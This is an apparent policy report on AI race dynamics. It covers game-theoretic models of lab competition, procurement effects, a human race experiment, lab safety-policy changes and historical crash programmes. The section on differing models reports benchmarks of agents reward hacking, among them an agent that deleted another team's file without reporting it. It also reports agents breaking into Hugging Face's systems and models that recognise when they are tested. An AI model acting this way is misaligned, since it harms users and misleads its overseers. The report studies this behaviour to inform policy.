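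(The 37 months come from putting the 3.1% into Gan's formula for arrival dates.)

The common rule in the last row is close to a ban on capability research. A milder version, which can delay arrival by at most 12 months, is closer to what a legislature might pass. It gives a takeoff period of 30 months and a 47% chance of catastrophe.

Devoting more computing power to safety helps, but competition offsets some of the benefit. If every lab had to put 25% of its computing power into safety, the chance of catastrophe under racing would fall from 75% to 53.6%. The labs would respond by raising the share they use for capability research from 50% to 75%, the most the requirement would allow. Under a common rule with the same share for safety, the chance would be 4.1%. An agreement on audits alone, such as the White House accord of September 2026, would not remove each lab's reason to hurry.

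### Prize or neglect

Racing raises the chance of catastrophe by about 69 percentage points over the common rule. The gap comes from the contest for the prize and from each lab's neglect of the harm it does to the others. The share due to each depends on which one the calculation removes first.

Removing the contest first lowers the chance from 75% to about 12%, which closes 91% of the gap and leaves little to attribute to the neglect. If the neglect is removed first, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest after that closes only 39% of the gap.

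The order in which the forces are removed matters because they multiply each other. Counting only a third of the harm triples the weight of every private reason to hurry, including the prize. Removing either force therefore also weakens the other, and the one removed first is credited with both effects. Gan reports both orders and their average, and repeats the analysis with a lower starting risk.

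| Share of the gap that the contest explains | Racing risk of 75% | Racing risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

At the lower risk, neglect of shared harm explains slightly more than the contest does. A government could weaken the contest by making victory less valuable, while liability for harm to others would address the neglect. Gan's figures don't justify using only one of these remedies.

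### What the model assumes

The 18 months and the 75% are inputs that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half of their computing power on capability research, and set k, the strength of the contest, to the value that makes them choose that half. The model therefore shows how much difference a common rule would make if an AI race were this fast and this dangerous, but not that a race would be. The result also depends on how quickly safety research is assumed to pay off.

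No value of k works for some inputs, such as a takeoff period shorter than about 13 months. The same danger is then concentrated in fewer months, so getting through them quickly has its own advantage. A lab whose rivals spend half of their computing power on research would do better either to slow down almost completely or to go as fast as possible. If k keeps its original value, takeoff periods of 9 or 12 months still lead the labs to spend 95% on capability research, with a 77% to 79% chance of catastrophe.

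The fit also fails when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%. Delay then prevents so little harm that labs would spend more than half of their computing power on capability even without a contest, so the contest isn't needed to explain that spending. Surveys of AI researchers put the median chance of catastrophe at 5 to 10%. Those surveys did not cover a full-speed takeoff, for which the figure should be higher, but anyone who applies them directly cannot use Gan's results to argue that the prize causes the race.

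The common rule also maximises only the labs' joint value, so it ignores what customers lose from waiting and what everyone else would lose in a catastrophe. Counting customers' losses would favour earlier deployment, while counting the wider losses from a catastrophe would favour more caution. The labs also choose one fixed research share for the whole period, which rules out the mutual adjustment that Fudenberg and Koh study.

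### A rival outside the rule

For the race-to-deploy argument, the most important omission is a foreign competitor. A Chinese lab that was seven months behind and went through the takeoff period at the same speed would finish after about 25 months. American labs that had agreed to take 69 months would lose by more than three and a half years. A common rule that slowed labs that much would have to bind both countries.

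A smaller slowdown could fit within the American labs' seven-month lead. If they spread their research over 25 months instead of 18, they would finish level with China. Interpolating between Gan's results suggests this would lower the chance of catastrophe from American labs from 75% to about 59%, though the estimate leaves out the danger from the Chinese lab itself. The "healthy lead" that supporters of speed want would bring this reduction only if the leader used it to slow down instead of racing on to protect it.

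Restraint by one competitor reduces the risk of catastrophe, but far less than a common rule would. In Gan's model of three labs, when one cuts its capability research to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three labs. The rivals' response in the model contradicts the common fear that they would exploit one lab's restraint.

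How rivals respond to a little restraint depends on how valuable the prize is. In Gan's equations, they slow down when the ratio of the prize to B is greater than N × (N − 2) and speed up when it is smaller. With two competitors this threshold is zero, so a rival that starts level always responds to a little restraint by slowing down a little too. This result assumes that both sides understand the danger and see each other's choices, so it would be rash to base national policy on it. But it does mean that self-interest doesn't automatically lead competitors to exploit a rival's caution. According to UChicago News, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a credible commitment to safety by one firm should make its competitors slow down.

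That result depends heavily on credibility. If every lab slowed to the pace of Gan's common rule, each would gain by speeding up again, so a voluntary promise would not last. A model from RAND, the American research institute, suggests that incentives will favour acceleration until countries design ways to coordinate based on a shared understanding of the global risks. *The IAEA Solution* offers one possible bargain, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a bargain can sometimes be self-enforcing.

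### What a government contract adds

None of these modellers was studying government contracts for AI, although the 2022 draft by Emery-Xu and colleagues mentions a model in which public procurement, like taxes on AI development, can encourage cooperation and reduce risk. One can infer from the modellers' equations that a contract's effect depends less on its size than on what a lab has to do to get it.

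A contract for whoever finishes first increases the reward for winning. In Armstrong's race with enmity at 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If a government pays the winner an extra 0.1 when its AI works, the second team has more to gain by overtaking, so the leader has to cut its safety to about 0.37, and the chance of disaster rises to 63%. If the government instead pays each team 0.1 unless there is a disaster, whoever wins, the leader can raise its safety to 0.44. The chance of disaster falls to 56%, because each team has more to lose from a disaster and no extra reason to finish first.

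The same distinction holds in Gan's model. Money for the winner raises P, the prize's share of the industry's value, while money that every surviving lab receives lowers it. Federal demand at its present size would have little effect, because it equals at most about 2% of the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. If it also added 2% to the industry's value, the chance of catastrophe would rise by about 1 percentage point with all the money going to the winner, or fall by about 1 point with the labs sharing it equally.

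If purchases were larger, how the government distributes the money would be important. If state demand added a quarter to the industry's value, the chance would rise from 75% to about 80% if the government gave all the money to the winner, and fall to about 65% if it divided the money equally. These estimates are interpolated between Gan's published cases and depend on all of his assumptions.

The Pentagon's agreements of July 2025 were closer to equal shares, since four leading labs got the same $200 million ceiling. Its newer preference for models it can deploy within 30 days of release moves away from equal shares, because it favours labs that bring out the latest model quickly. The effect is probably small while several labs can meet the deadline.

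Rewarding safety directly requires a contract that a careless lab would lose. The GSA has roughly this power, because it can suspend a product whose supplier weakens the guardrails. Revenue from such contracts can cover reports, tests and incident notices, which are cheap, but not the safety spending in Gan's calculations. Anthropic's commitments, nearly all for computing, average more than $100 billion a year to the end of 2030. Moving 20% of that computing to safety would cost over $20 billion a year, about seven times what the federal government commits to AI. Safeguards on that scale would have to come from a law or an agreement that binds every lab.

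Many contracts do neither of these things. A ministry that buys chatbot licences at a standard price, from any supplier that meets its needs, gives no lab a special reason to hurry or to be careful. Gan leaves such revenue out of the labs' decisions, but it could still matter by adding to their resources. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner. When there are few firms, the extra money can also make AGI safer, because each firm can afford more safety as well as more speed, but when there are many, it makes the race more dangerous. The same purchase could therefore help or harm depending on how many firms are competing, and the ministry cannot tell which from the contract.

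## What people and companies do under race pressure

Formal models assume that competitors respond rationally to each other. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people actually respond by having them race for small sums of money. Companies are harder to study because when a lab shortens a test or rewrites a policy, several other things have usually changed at the same time.

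### A race for two pounds

The players, recruited online, raced in pairs, each playing a company seeking "technological supremacy". In every round, both chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid slightly more. A race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, for an average of nine.

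Whoever had taken more steps at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. The winner, but not the loser, could then suffer a "setback" and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

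Under these rules, a player can earn much more by being a little reckless. The table shows one player's expected earnings, in units, for a race of exactly nine rounds.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | One Unsafe move against a rival who is always Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

One Unsafe move breaks the tie and adds little risk, so a player who makes it does well even when the maximum risk is 90%. If both players choose Unsafe on every move at that level, they lose almost everything.

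Players chose Unsafe in 58% of the 2,888 decisions in the main analysis, which covers 338 people from the second round onwards. Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data, and neither held. Players facing a 90% maximum risk were no more careful than those facing 60%, and both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. How much risk each person liked to take, as measured by a separate gambling task, did not predict who would choose Unsafe.

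The 10% group did choose Unsafe more often, at 64%. But the researchers added this group after seeing how the others had behaved, and recruited it from a different mix of people. South Africans made up 69% of it, compared with 23% of the 60% group. Once the analysis adjusts for nationality, age, sex and willingness to take risks, the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Copying the rival

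Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. This is the result that has attracted attention, and it came from exploratory analysis, which looks for patterns that were not predicted in advance. In the fullest versions of the main logistic regression, the coefficient for the rival's last move is 0.61 or 0.64, which means the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high (e^0.61 to e^0.64) after a rival chose it. A player otherwise equally likely to choose either option would then choose Unsafe about 65% of the time.

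How strong the effect looks depends on the type of analysis.

| Analysis | Odds of Unsafe after a rival's Unsafe move | Chance of Unsafe, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler regressions | × 2.3 to 2.4 | 70% |
| Fullest regressions | × 1.8 to 1.9 | 65% |
| Preregistered type of model | × 1.3 | 57% |

The last model accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout the race, and its estimate falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. So part of the larger effect may come from pairs settling into a habit rather than from players reacting to each other's latest move. But all three estimates are in the same direction, and copying a rival is also common in other repeated games.

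The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is weaker. In the simpler regressions, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, if position mattered at all. The fullest regression supports the claim only after a round in which both players chose Safe, when falling one step behind raises the odds of Unsafe by about a third. If a player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, falling behind lowers the odds by about a sixth.

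Even where players behind in the race did take more risks, the game's rules may be the reason, rather than fear. Only winners could suffer a setback, so Unsafe moves could hurt a player only if they led to a win or a tie, which gave a losing player good reason to gamble.

### From players to labs

The experiment can't show that competition makes people less careful, because every player had a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han varied the danger but not the competition. A test of race pressure would need a comparison group whose members developed the same technology alone, or one in which second place paid nearly as well as first.

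Players who chose Unsafe risked only their own money, whereas a lab that releases a dangerous model can harm people who had no part in the decision. Real labs could therefore be more reckless than the players. But lawyers, regulators, worried employees and customers who may leave after an accident could restrain labs, and lab executives can talk to each other, unlike the anonymous players.

The game does show that people can match a rival's risks without having an unusual appetite for danger. A minister or chief executive might react the same way, so the experiment is a reason to look for copying among labs and states. But the effect was measured over a £2 prize, so we can't use it to estimate how much copying to expect.

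### Less time to test

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a May launch date. One person told the paper that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

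The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test its models, down from months. Some testers of its o3 model got less than a week, while a person who had tested GPT-4 remembered having six months. METR, an outside evaluator, wrote that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time. OpenAI said automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient.

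Both accounts can be true. If automation made testing ten times as fast, the work that took six months for GPT-4 would take about two and a half weeks, and a tester with one week could do about 40% of it. Skipping the other 60% would be a real cut in testing, even though better tools accounted for most of the reduction in time. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing how many tests it ran on each model, which version it tested, and how many serious faults it found only after release.

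Automation also does little about models that can recognise when they are being tested, a problem Bengio and colleagues give as one reason reliable testing has become harder. Repeating a test a thousand times helps little if the model behaves differently afterwards. Labs are giving testers less time, even though each model may need longer testing.

Outside testing has continued since then. The UK's AI Security Institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) on 1 December, two weeks after GPT-6.2 came out. In the tests, both OpenAI models broke into a realistic company network in which the testers had not planted a way in. Such work takes skill and extensive access. But the publication date doesn't show when the institute first got the models, and labs do not routinely report how long each tester had, so nobody outside the labs can tell whether testing times are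 still falling.

### Safety reports that came late

A lab normally publishes a safety report, often called a model card or system card, when it releases a major model. In spring and summer 2025, three companies released models without one.

| Model | Release | Safety report | The company's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | About three weeks later | The release was experimental, and Google had already tested the model |
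| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No separate report | GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | About six weeks later | An adviser said xAI had tested for dangerous abilities |

Google's reply is the least convincing. Labelling a model "experimental" doesn't make it less dangerous if the public can use it. OpenAI had a better argument, since it already sold more capable models and a new report might have added little. Dan Hendrycks, the adviser who defended xAI, also co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*. He may well have been right that the company ran tests, but nobody else could judge the results until it published them.

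A late report is weaker evidence of danger than a short test, because the lab may have done all the work and not written it up. The delay still matters because customers decide whether to use a model, and attackers start probing it, in the first weeks after its release.

California's SB 53 now requires developers to publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new frontier model. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, the date independent testers give for the model's release. It covers the model's biological, chemical and hacking abilities and its ability to improve AI. One on-time report doesn't prove that the law worked, but if developers across the industry now publish on time while competition is as fierce as before, that would suggest a fairly modest rule can offset race pressure, at least on reporting.

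### Promises that depend on rivals

Some safety policies explicitly allow a lab to do less if its competitors do less. Anthropic's October 2024 policy included a footnote allowing the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. If it did so, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

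In April 2025, OpenAI added a similar clause allowing it to adjust its own requirements if another lab released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the danger had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other lab's. It is unclear whether OpenAI has used the clause.

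The reasoning behind such clauses is sound only for dangers that a rival has already created. If criminals can already get detailed help with a weapon from one model, blocking the same help in another prevents less harm. But a competitor's weak protection against hacking doesn't justify relaxing protection against biological weapons, and a second careless lab can still add risk by making a dangerous ability cheaper or easier to find.

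The clauses also resemble a strategy from the race experiment, in which a player starts with Safe and then copies the rival's last move. Two players who follow it stay safe indefinitely, but if one makes a mistake or wrongly believes the other has played Unsafe, both can end up playing Unsafe repeatedly. OpenAI's promise to confirm the facts before acting is therefore the most valuable part of its clause.

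### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, is the clearest case of a lab weakening a commitment because of competitors. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that under the original September 2023 policy, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that situation.

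Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed the promise on 24 February. An executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Anthropic gives a fuller defence in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026), which describes a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one lab paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the lab that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits that "this situation has not yet arisen", but says it is likely enough to prepare for.

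Anthropic loosened its promise because of what it expected rivals to do. That may be prudent, since a company cannot easily rewrite its policy during a crisis. But a rival that reads the policy learns that Anthropic no longer promises to stop alone, which gives the rival slightly less reason to stop.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two are close for weapons that people already know how to make, where Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections and expects to meet its own recommendation for the industry. They differ more for AI that could replace all of the company's researchers or roughly double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic recommends that every lab with such AI make a strong argument that not even hackers backed by a leading state could steal and misuse its model. Anthropic itself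 plans to complete ambitious security research projects, log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for trouble.

A company that thinks a protection is necessary but won't commit to it unless its competitors do is showing roughly how much safety it might give up to stay competitive. That amount is greatest at the threshold where Anthropic itself says every other threat could develop very quickly.

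The policy also has a clause that depends on what rivals do, but it works in the opposite direction from OpenAI's. Anthropic commits to follow its stricter recommendations when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. If every lab adopted OpenAI's approach, strict safeguards would hold until one lab dropped them, whereas under Anthropic's approach the stricter safeguards would begin only once the labs could check on each other. Anthropic's approach starts with weaker safeguards, but a single defector does less damage because fewer safeguards depend on trust.

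The change also had benefits. Anthropic now has to publish a safety "roadmap" and regular risk reports, and aims to have outside experts review the reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the use of models by the company itself as well as by customers, which matters because the most capable models run inside the company first. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October, nearly three months early, Anthropic met its goal of building an automated system that finds ways around its biological-weapons safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic set that goal and judged whether it had met it, and describes the roadmap's goals as public targets rather than hard commitments. It revised the policy four more times between February and July, so a rival or regulator can't rely on any version for long.

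Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic activated part of the policy in November. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk and funded Han's work on the race experiment, condemned the company for racing towards AI that can build its own successors.

Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The company had earlier stopped promising to do roughly this.

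The pause is narrower than the old pledge, which also covered training. Still, Anthropic gave up potential sales just before its planned stock market listing, even though no promise required it to. Chief executive Dario Amodei announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he argues that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of the people who build it. It is not yet known how long the pause will last or whether rivals will use it to catch up.

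### Caution under competition

Race pressure does not always determine what labs release, and they have repeatedly held work back. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it feared misuse, then released larger versions in stages until November. It had few close competitors at the time, so the delay did it little harm.

The examples from 2025 are more informative because competition was much stronger. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May. The companies acted without proof of danger, contrary to what a simple race model predicts. In July, OpenAI postponed its first open-weight language model in years to run more safety tests. Chief executive Sam Altman pointed out that nobody could take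 the weights back once they were public. OpenAI released the model in August.

Most of these precautions required little sacrifice. A filter for questions about biological weapons inconveniences some scientists, but few paying customers need what it blocks. OpenAI earns nothing directly from weights it gives away, so a few weeks' delay cost it little revenue. Moonshot's removal of hacking material set Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability back by only about 16 days. Labs seem quite willing to be careful when it means losing only days or a few customers. Anthropic's November pause is the strongest counterexample, because general release of its best models is central to its business.

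### The same race, very different models

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security start-up Gray Swan in early December 2026, shows how much models from competing labs can differ. One of its tests measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that was asked to free up space in shared storage, deleted a large file another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

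Each model attempts 25 scenarios, with five repeats of every variant. Its score is the average share of runs in which it cheats. The figures for Anthropic, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
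| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The small differences at the top may be luck, because 0.8% is a single run if a model makes only 125 runs, the minimum for this design. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to be luck.

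These companies compete for many of the same customers, so competition alone can't determine how their models behave. The character of each company can't either, because Google DeepMind's three models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, nearly the full range of the table, and Neon and Hydrogen appeared within a week of each other. Decisions about individual models, such as how the lab trains each one and how much it spends on training, evidently matter a great deal.

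Another test gives a different ranking. In July, AISI published a study of cheating in its hacking tests, using an automated monitor that may miss some cases. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports the results for five OpenAI and Anthropic models. The models tried to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, and both Anthropic models cheated less than any of the three OpenAI models. The institute tested older models on other tasks, so the two studies don't contradict each other. But a buyer would be mistaken to treat either ranking as a general measure of a lab's honesty. AISI thinks cheating depends heavily on how a lab trains its model as well as on how capable the model is.

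Neither study measures oversight, such as how long a lab tested its model, whether a safety team could have stopped the release, or what the lab would do if it found a serious fault a day before launch. A low cheating rate means only that a model usually behaved well in those tests. OpenAI has the best score in the table, yet its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during one of OpenAI's own tests earlier in the year. The tested models may behave better than those in that incident, partly because of it, but training an agent to behave well is a separate job from containing one that misbehaves.

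Labs also have a commercial reason to reduce cheating, because a company that lets an agent work unsupervised doesn't want it to delete another team's files. Competition can therefore improve the safeguards that customers notice while weakening those they don't, such as tests of whether a model would help terrorists or evade the lab's own controls. Gray Swan's figures are encouraging mainly about the safeguards that customers notice.

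### What departures show

Employees who resign can reveal problems that outside tests miss. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligent AI, resigned and wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had struggled to get computing power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had much more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

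Leike's complaint about computing power deserves more weight than his claim about culture because other people could check it, and Fortune's reporting on the promised 20% later confirmed it. His claim about culture may also be true, but another employee could see the same decisions as a reasonable balance.

Departures are a biased sample of employees' views, because satisfied employees rarely publish their reasons for staying and unhappy ones may keep quiet to protect their careers or shares. Leike joined Anthropic later that month, which gave him a stake in a competitor, though it also suggests he did not object to building frontier AI itself. A specific decision with a date and a document behind it is much better evidence than a count of resignations, which would mean little without knowing how many safety staff each lab has and how often they leave for ordinary reasons.

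### Competition, or something else?

Race pressure could explain why a lab shortens a test or weakens a promise, but there are at least three other possible explanations. Testing may have become cheaper, new managers may have different priorities, or the lab may have learned that a danger was smaller, or harder to measure, than it had thought. Each explanation leads to slightly different predictions.

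| Explanation | What one would expect to see | What the cases show |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Cuts close to rivals' launches | OpenAI announced GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference |
| Cheaper testing | Less time, but no more faults missed | OpenAI cites automation but has given no figures that would settle it |
| New management | Cuts after a change of leadership, at that company | OpenAI replaced most of its board six months before GPT-4o, but Google and xAI also published late |
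| Changed view of risk | Looser rules only where danger looks smaller | Labs tightened biological safeguards in 2025, while Anthropic's largest gap is at its most dangerous threshold |

Competition is the most likely reason for the GPT-4o rush, because better testing tools don't easily explain a fixed launch date next to a rival's event. The new board may have made it easier for managers to insist on that date, so both causes could have worked together. The reason for the shorter tests in 2025 is less clear, because automation does save time.

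Anthropic's case has the best evidence because the company itself names competition as the reason, though a stated reason isn't always the main one. Blaming rivals sounds better than admitting that the company could not meet its own standard. The July policy also says that nobody can yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model is dangerous. That difficulty would have forced changes to the old system of fixed thresholds even without rivals, but it would not have required Anthropic to drop the promise to pause.

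Version 3.0 took effect on the day of Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic over military use. Anthropic did not improvise the new policy after the ultimatum, since the company's updates page shows that at least one goal in the accompanying roadmap was already in place on 19 February. Months of pressure from the Pentagon might still have influenced the policy, although nothing in the company's explanation suggests this.

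Better evidence would come from comparing similar releases that differ mainly in how close a rival was to launching. Researchers would need to know when testers got each model, which version they tested, what faults they found and when the rival launched. Labs have most of this information but publish little of it. InternetUA notes that most public data on model safety comes from the developers' own evaluations, and Bengio and colleagues say evidence on AI's risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. They warn governments that acting too early could entrench ineffective rules, but they also warn against waiting for conclusive data.

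In the clearest cases, the rivals are American. OpenAI was trying to get ahead of Google, and Anthropic's policy refers to other AI developers without singling out foreign ones. To the extent that competition shortened tests or weakened promises, much of the pressure came from companies that a single national law could bind. If a government relaxed its rules to help these labs beat China, they would still face the same pressure from each other.

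## What earlier crash programmes show about buying fast and testing less

AI labs publish little about what they skip when they hurry. Older government programmes are better documented, in audits and declassified files, and three American ones treated evidence and testing very differently. During the "missile gap" of 1957–1961, the United States bought weapons to close a Soviet lead that did not exist. In Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 vaccine programme, it bought vaccines early but waited for the decisive tests before using them. It bought hundreds of F-35 fighters before it had finished testing them.

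These three contrasting cases show where crash programmes saved time and what their mistakes led to. Three cases are too few to establish how often such programmes succeed, and none involved buying AI.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced its first successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched the satellite Sputnik. In November American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 operational ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. The United States planned to have 65 by 1961.

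*Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird's CIA collection, reprints a history by the journalist Fred Kaplan that traces where the figure of 500 came from. Air Force analysts had earlier predicted 500 Soviet bombers, partly because they thought the Soviets would need about that many to destroy their American targets. When the bombers failed to appear, the analysts predicted the same number of missiles instead.

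Later forecasts fell steadily. The figures below are for Soviet ICBMs ready to fire in mid-1961, except in the last row, where the main estimate is for September. They come from Bird and Bird and from two estimates the State Department has since published, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* and *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

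| Date of estimate | Main estimate | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | About 140 |
| August 1960 | Between the other two | About 200 | About 50 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | "A few" |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | About 50 | 10–25 |

Day's *Of myths and missiles* puts the true number at four. The first American ICBM had become operational in September 1959, and the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* concludes that the United States never had fewer deployed ICBMs than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap.

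The error arose partly because, until January 1960, officials told Congress how many missiles the Soviets *could* build rather than how many they probably would, and critics compared that figure with what the United States planned to build. Analysts also struggled to interpret the lack of evidence. By August 1958 the CIA had detected only six Soviet ICBM tests, although Convair, which made the American Atlas missile, thought a missile needed at least 20 before it was ready. Some Air Force officers argued that the Soviets were hiding finished missiles in barns and monasteries. In fact, the first Soviet ICBM worked but was too cumbersome to deploy widely, and Soviet leaders had decided to wait for a better one.

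That mistake is easy to repeat with AI. The race-to-deploy argument depends on what a rival has put into service, and a laboratory success shows only what the rival can do.

Several people and institutions benefited from the high numbers. The Air Force wanted a large missile force and gave the highest estimates. Thomas Lanphier, a Convair executive, told Senator Stuart Symington, who hoped to become president, that the CIA was undercounting Soviet tests. An official investigation found nothing to support the claim. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who boasted that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages", wanted Americans to think he was stronger than he was.

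However, an agency's self-interest is not enough to show that its estimate is wrong. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, which gave them a reason to play down the threat. Others dismissed their figures because of this, but those figures were the closest to the truth. Satellite photographs and a Soviet officer spying for the West settled which estimate was right. The first successful satellite mission photographed more Soviet territory than all 24 earlier spy-plane flights combined.

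By then the fear had already influenced spending. After Sputnik the United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic attack programmes at once. Reeves, in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises*, recalls that early in Kennedy's presidency a newspaper reported in a headline that his own defence study had found no evidence of a gap. Seven weeks later, in his *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget* (1961), Kennedy asked for ten more Polaris missile submarines, bringing the total to 29, and for twice the capacity to produce Minuteman ICBMs. The Polaris increases alone came to $1.34 billion. He called this an "insurance philosophy".

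Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said in his "Mutual Deterrence" speech (1967) that the United States had 1,000 Minuteman launchers and 41 Polaris submarines. He acknowledged that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans.

Some of the purchases made sense anyway. A submarine that can survive a surprise attack is useful whether the enemy has four missiles or 400, and the Soviets did build a large force later in the decade. A government buying AI could sort its own plans by whether they depend on what a rival is doing. Secure computers and trained testers are worth having even if China is well behind, but putting a poorly tested model into service because China is supposedly about to do the same is worthwhile only if China really is about to.

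Evidence about the rival is better now in one respect, because anyone can download and test most leading Chinese models. Present estimates of the gap therefore differ by months rather than by a factor of 50. But it is nearly as hard to see from outside how far the Chinese armed forces have adopted those models as it was to see missile launchers in 1959.

### Operation Warp Speed

President Trump announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020, which aimed to deliver 300 million doses of a COVID-19 vaccine by January 2021. Developing a vaccine usually takes ten years or more, and much of that is waiting. A company finishes one trial, studies the results, raises money for the next, and expands its factories only once the vaccine looks likely to work.

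The government removed much of the waiting by taking on the financial risk. By the end of August it had made deals worth up to about $11 billion with the developers of six vaccines. Moderna's deals totalled about $2.5 billion and covered development and 100 million doses. Pfizer took no development money but agreed to sell 100 million doses for $1.95 billion. The government would pay only if regulators authorised the vaccine and Pfizer delivered it.

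GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) found that development "followed traditional practices, with some adaptations". Companies overlapped trial phases with each other and with animal studies, and manufactured vaccines on a large scale before they had final results. Officials also helped companies get supplies. One vaccine factory was waiting four to twelve weeks for materials that used to arrive within one, and by December the government had given 18 supply contracts priority, according to FDAnews.

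The COVID-19 vaccine programme kept the large trials. Pfizer and Moderna both began theirs on 27 July, with about 44,000 and 30,000 volunteers, roughly half of whom received a placebo. In Pfizer's main analysis, 162 people in the placebo group and eight in the vaccine group caught COVID-19. Because the groups were almost equal in size, the vaccine's efficacy was about 1 − 8 ÷ 162, or 95%. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised Pfizer's vaccine for emergency use on 11 December and Moderna's a week later.

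Manufacturing during the trials was a bet whose value is easy to calculate. Let p be the chance that the vaccine works, C the cost of early production, T the number of months saved and v the value of having the vaccine a month sooner. If the vaccine fails, the government loses C. If it works, the government would have had to pay for production anyway, so early manufacture pays when

**p × T × v > (1 − p) × C**

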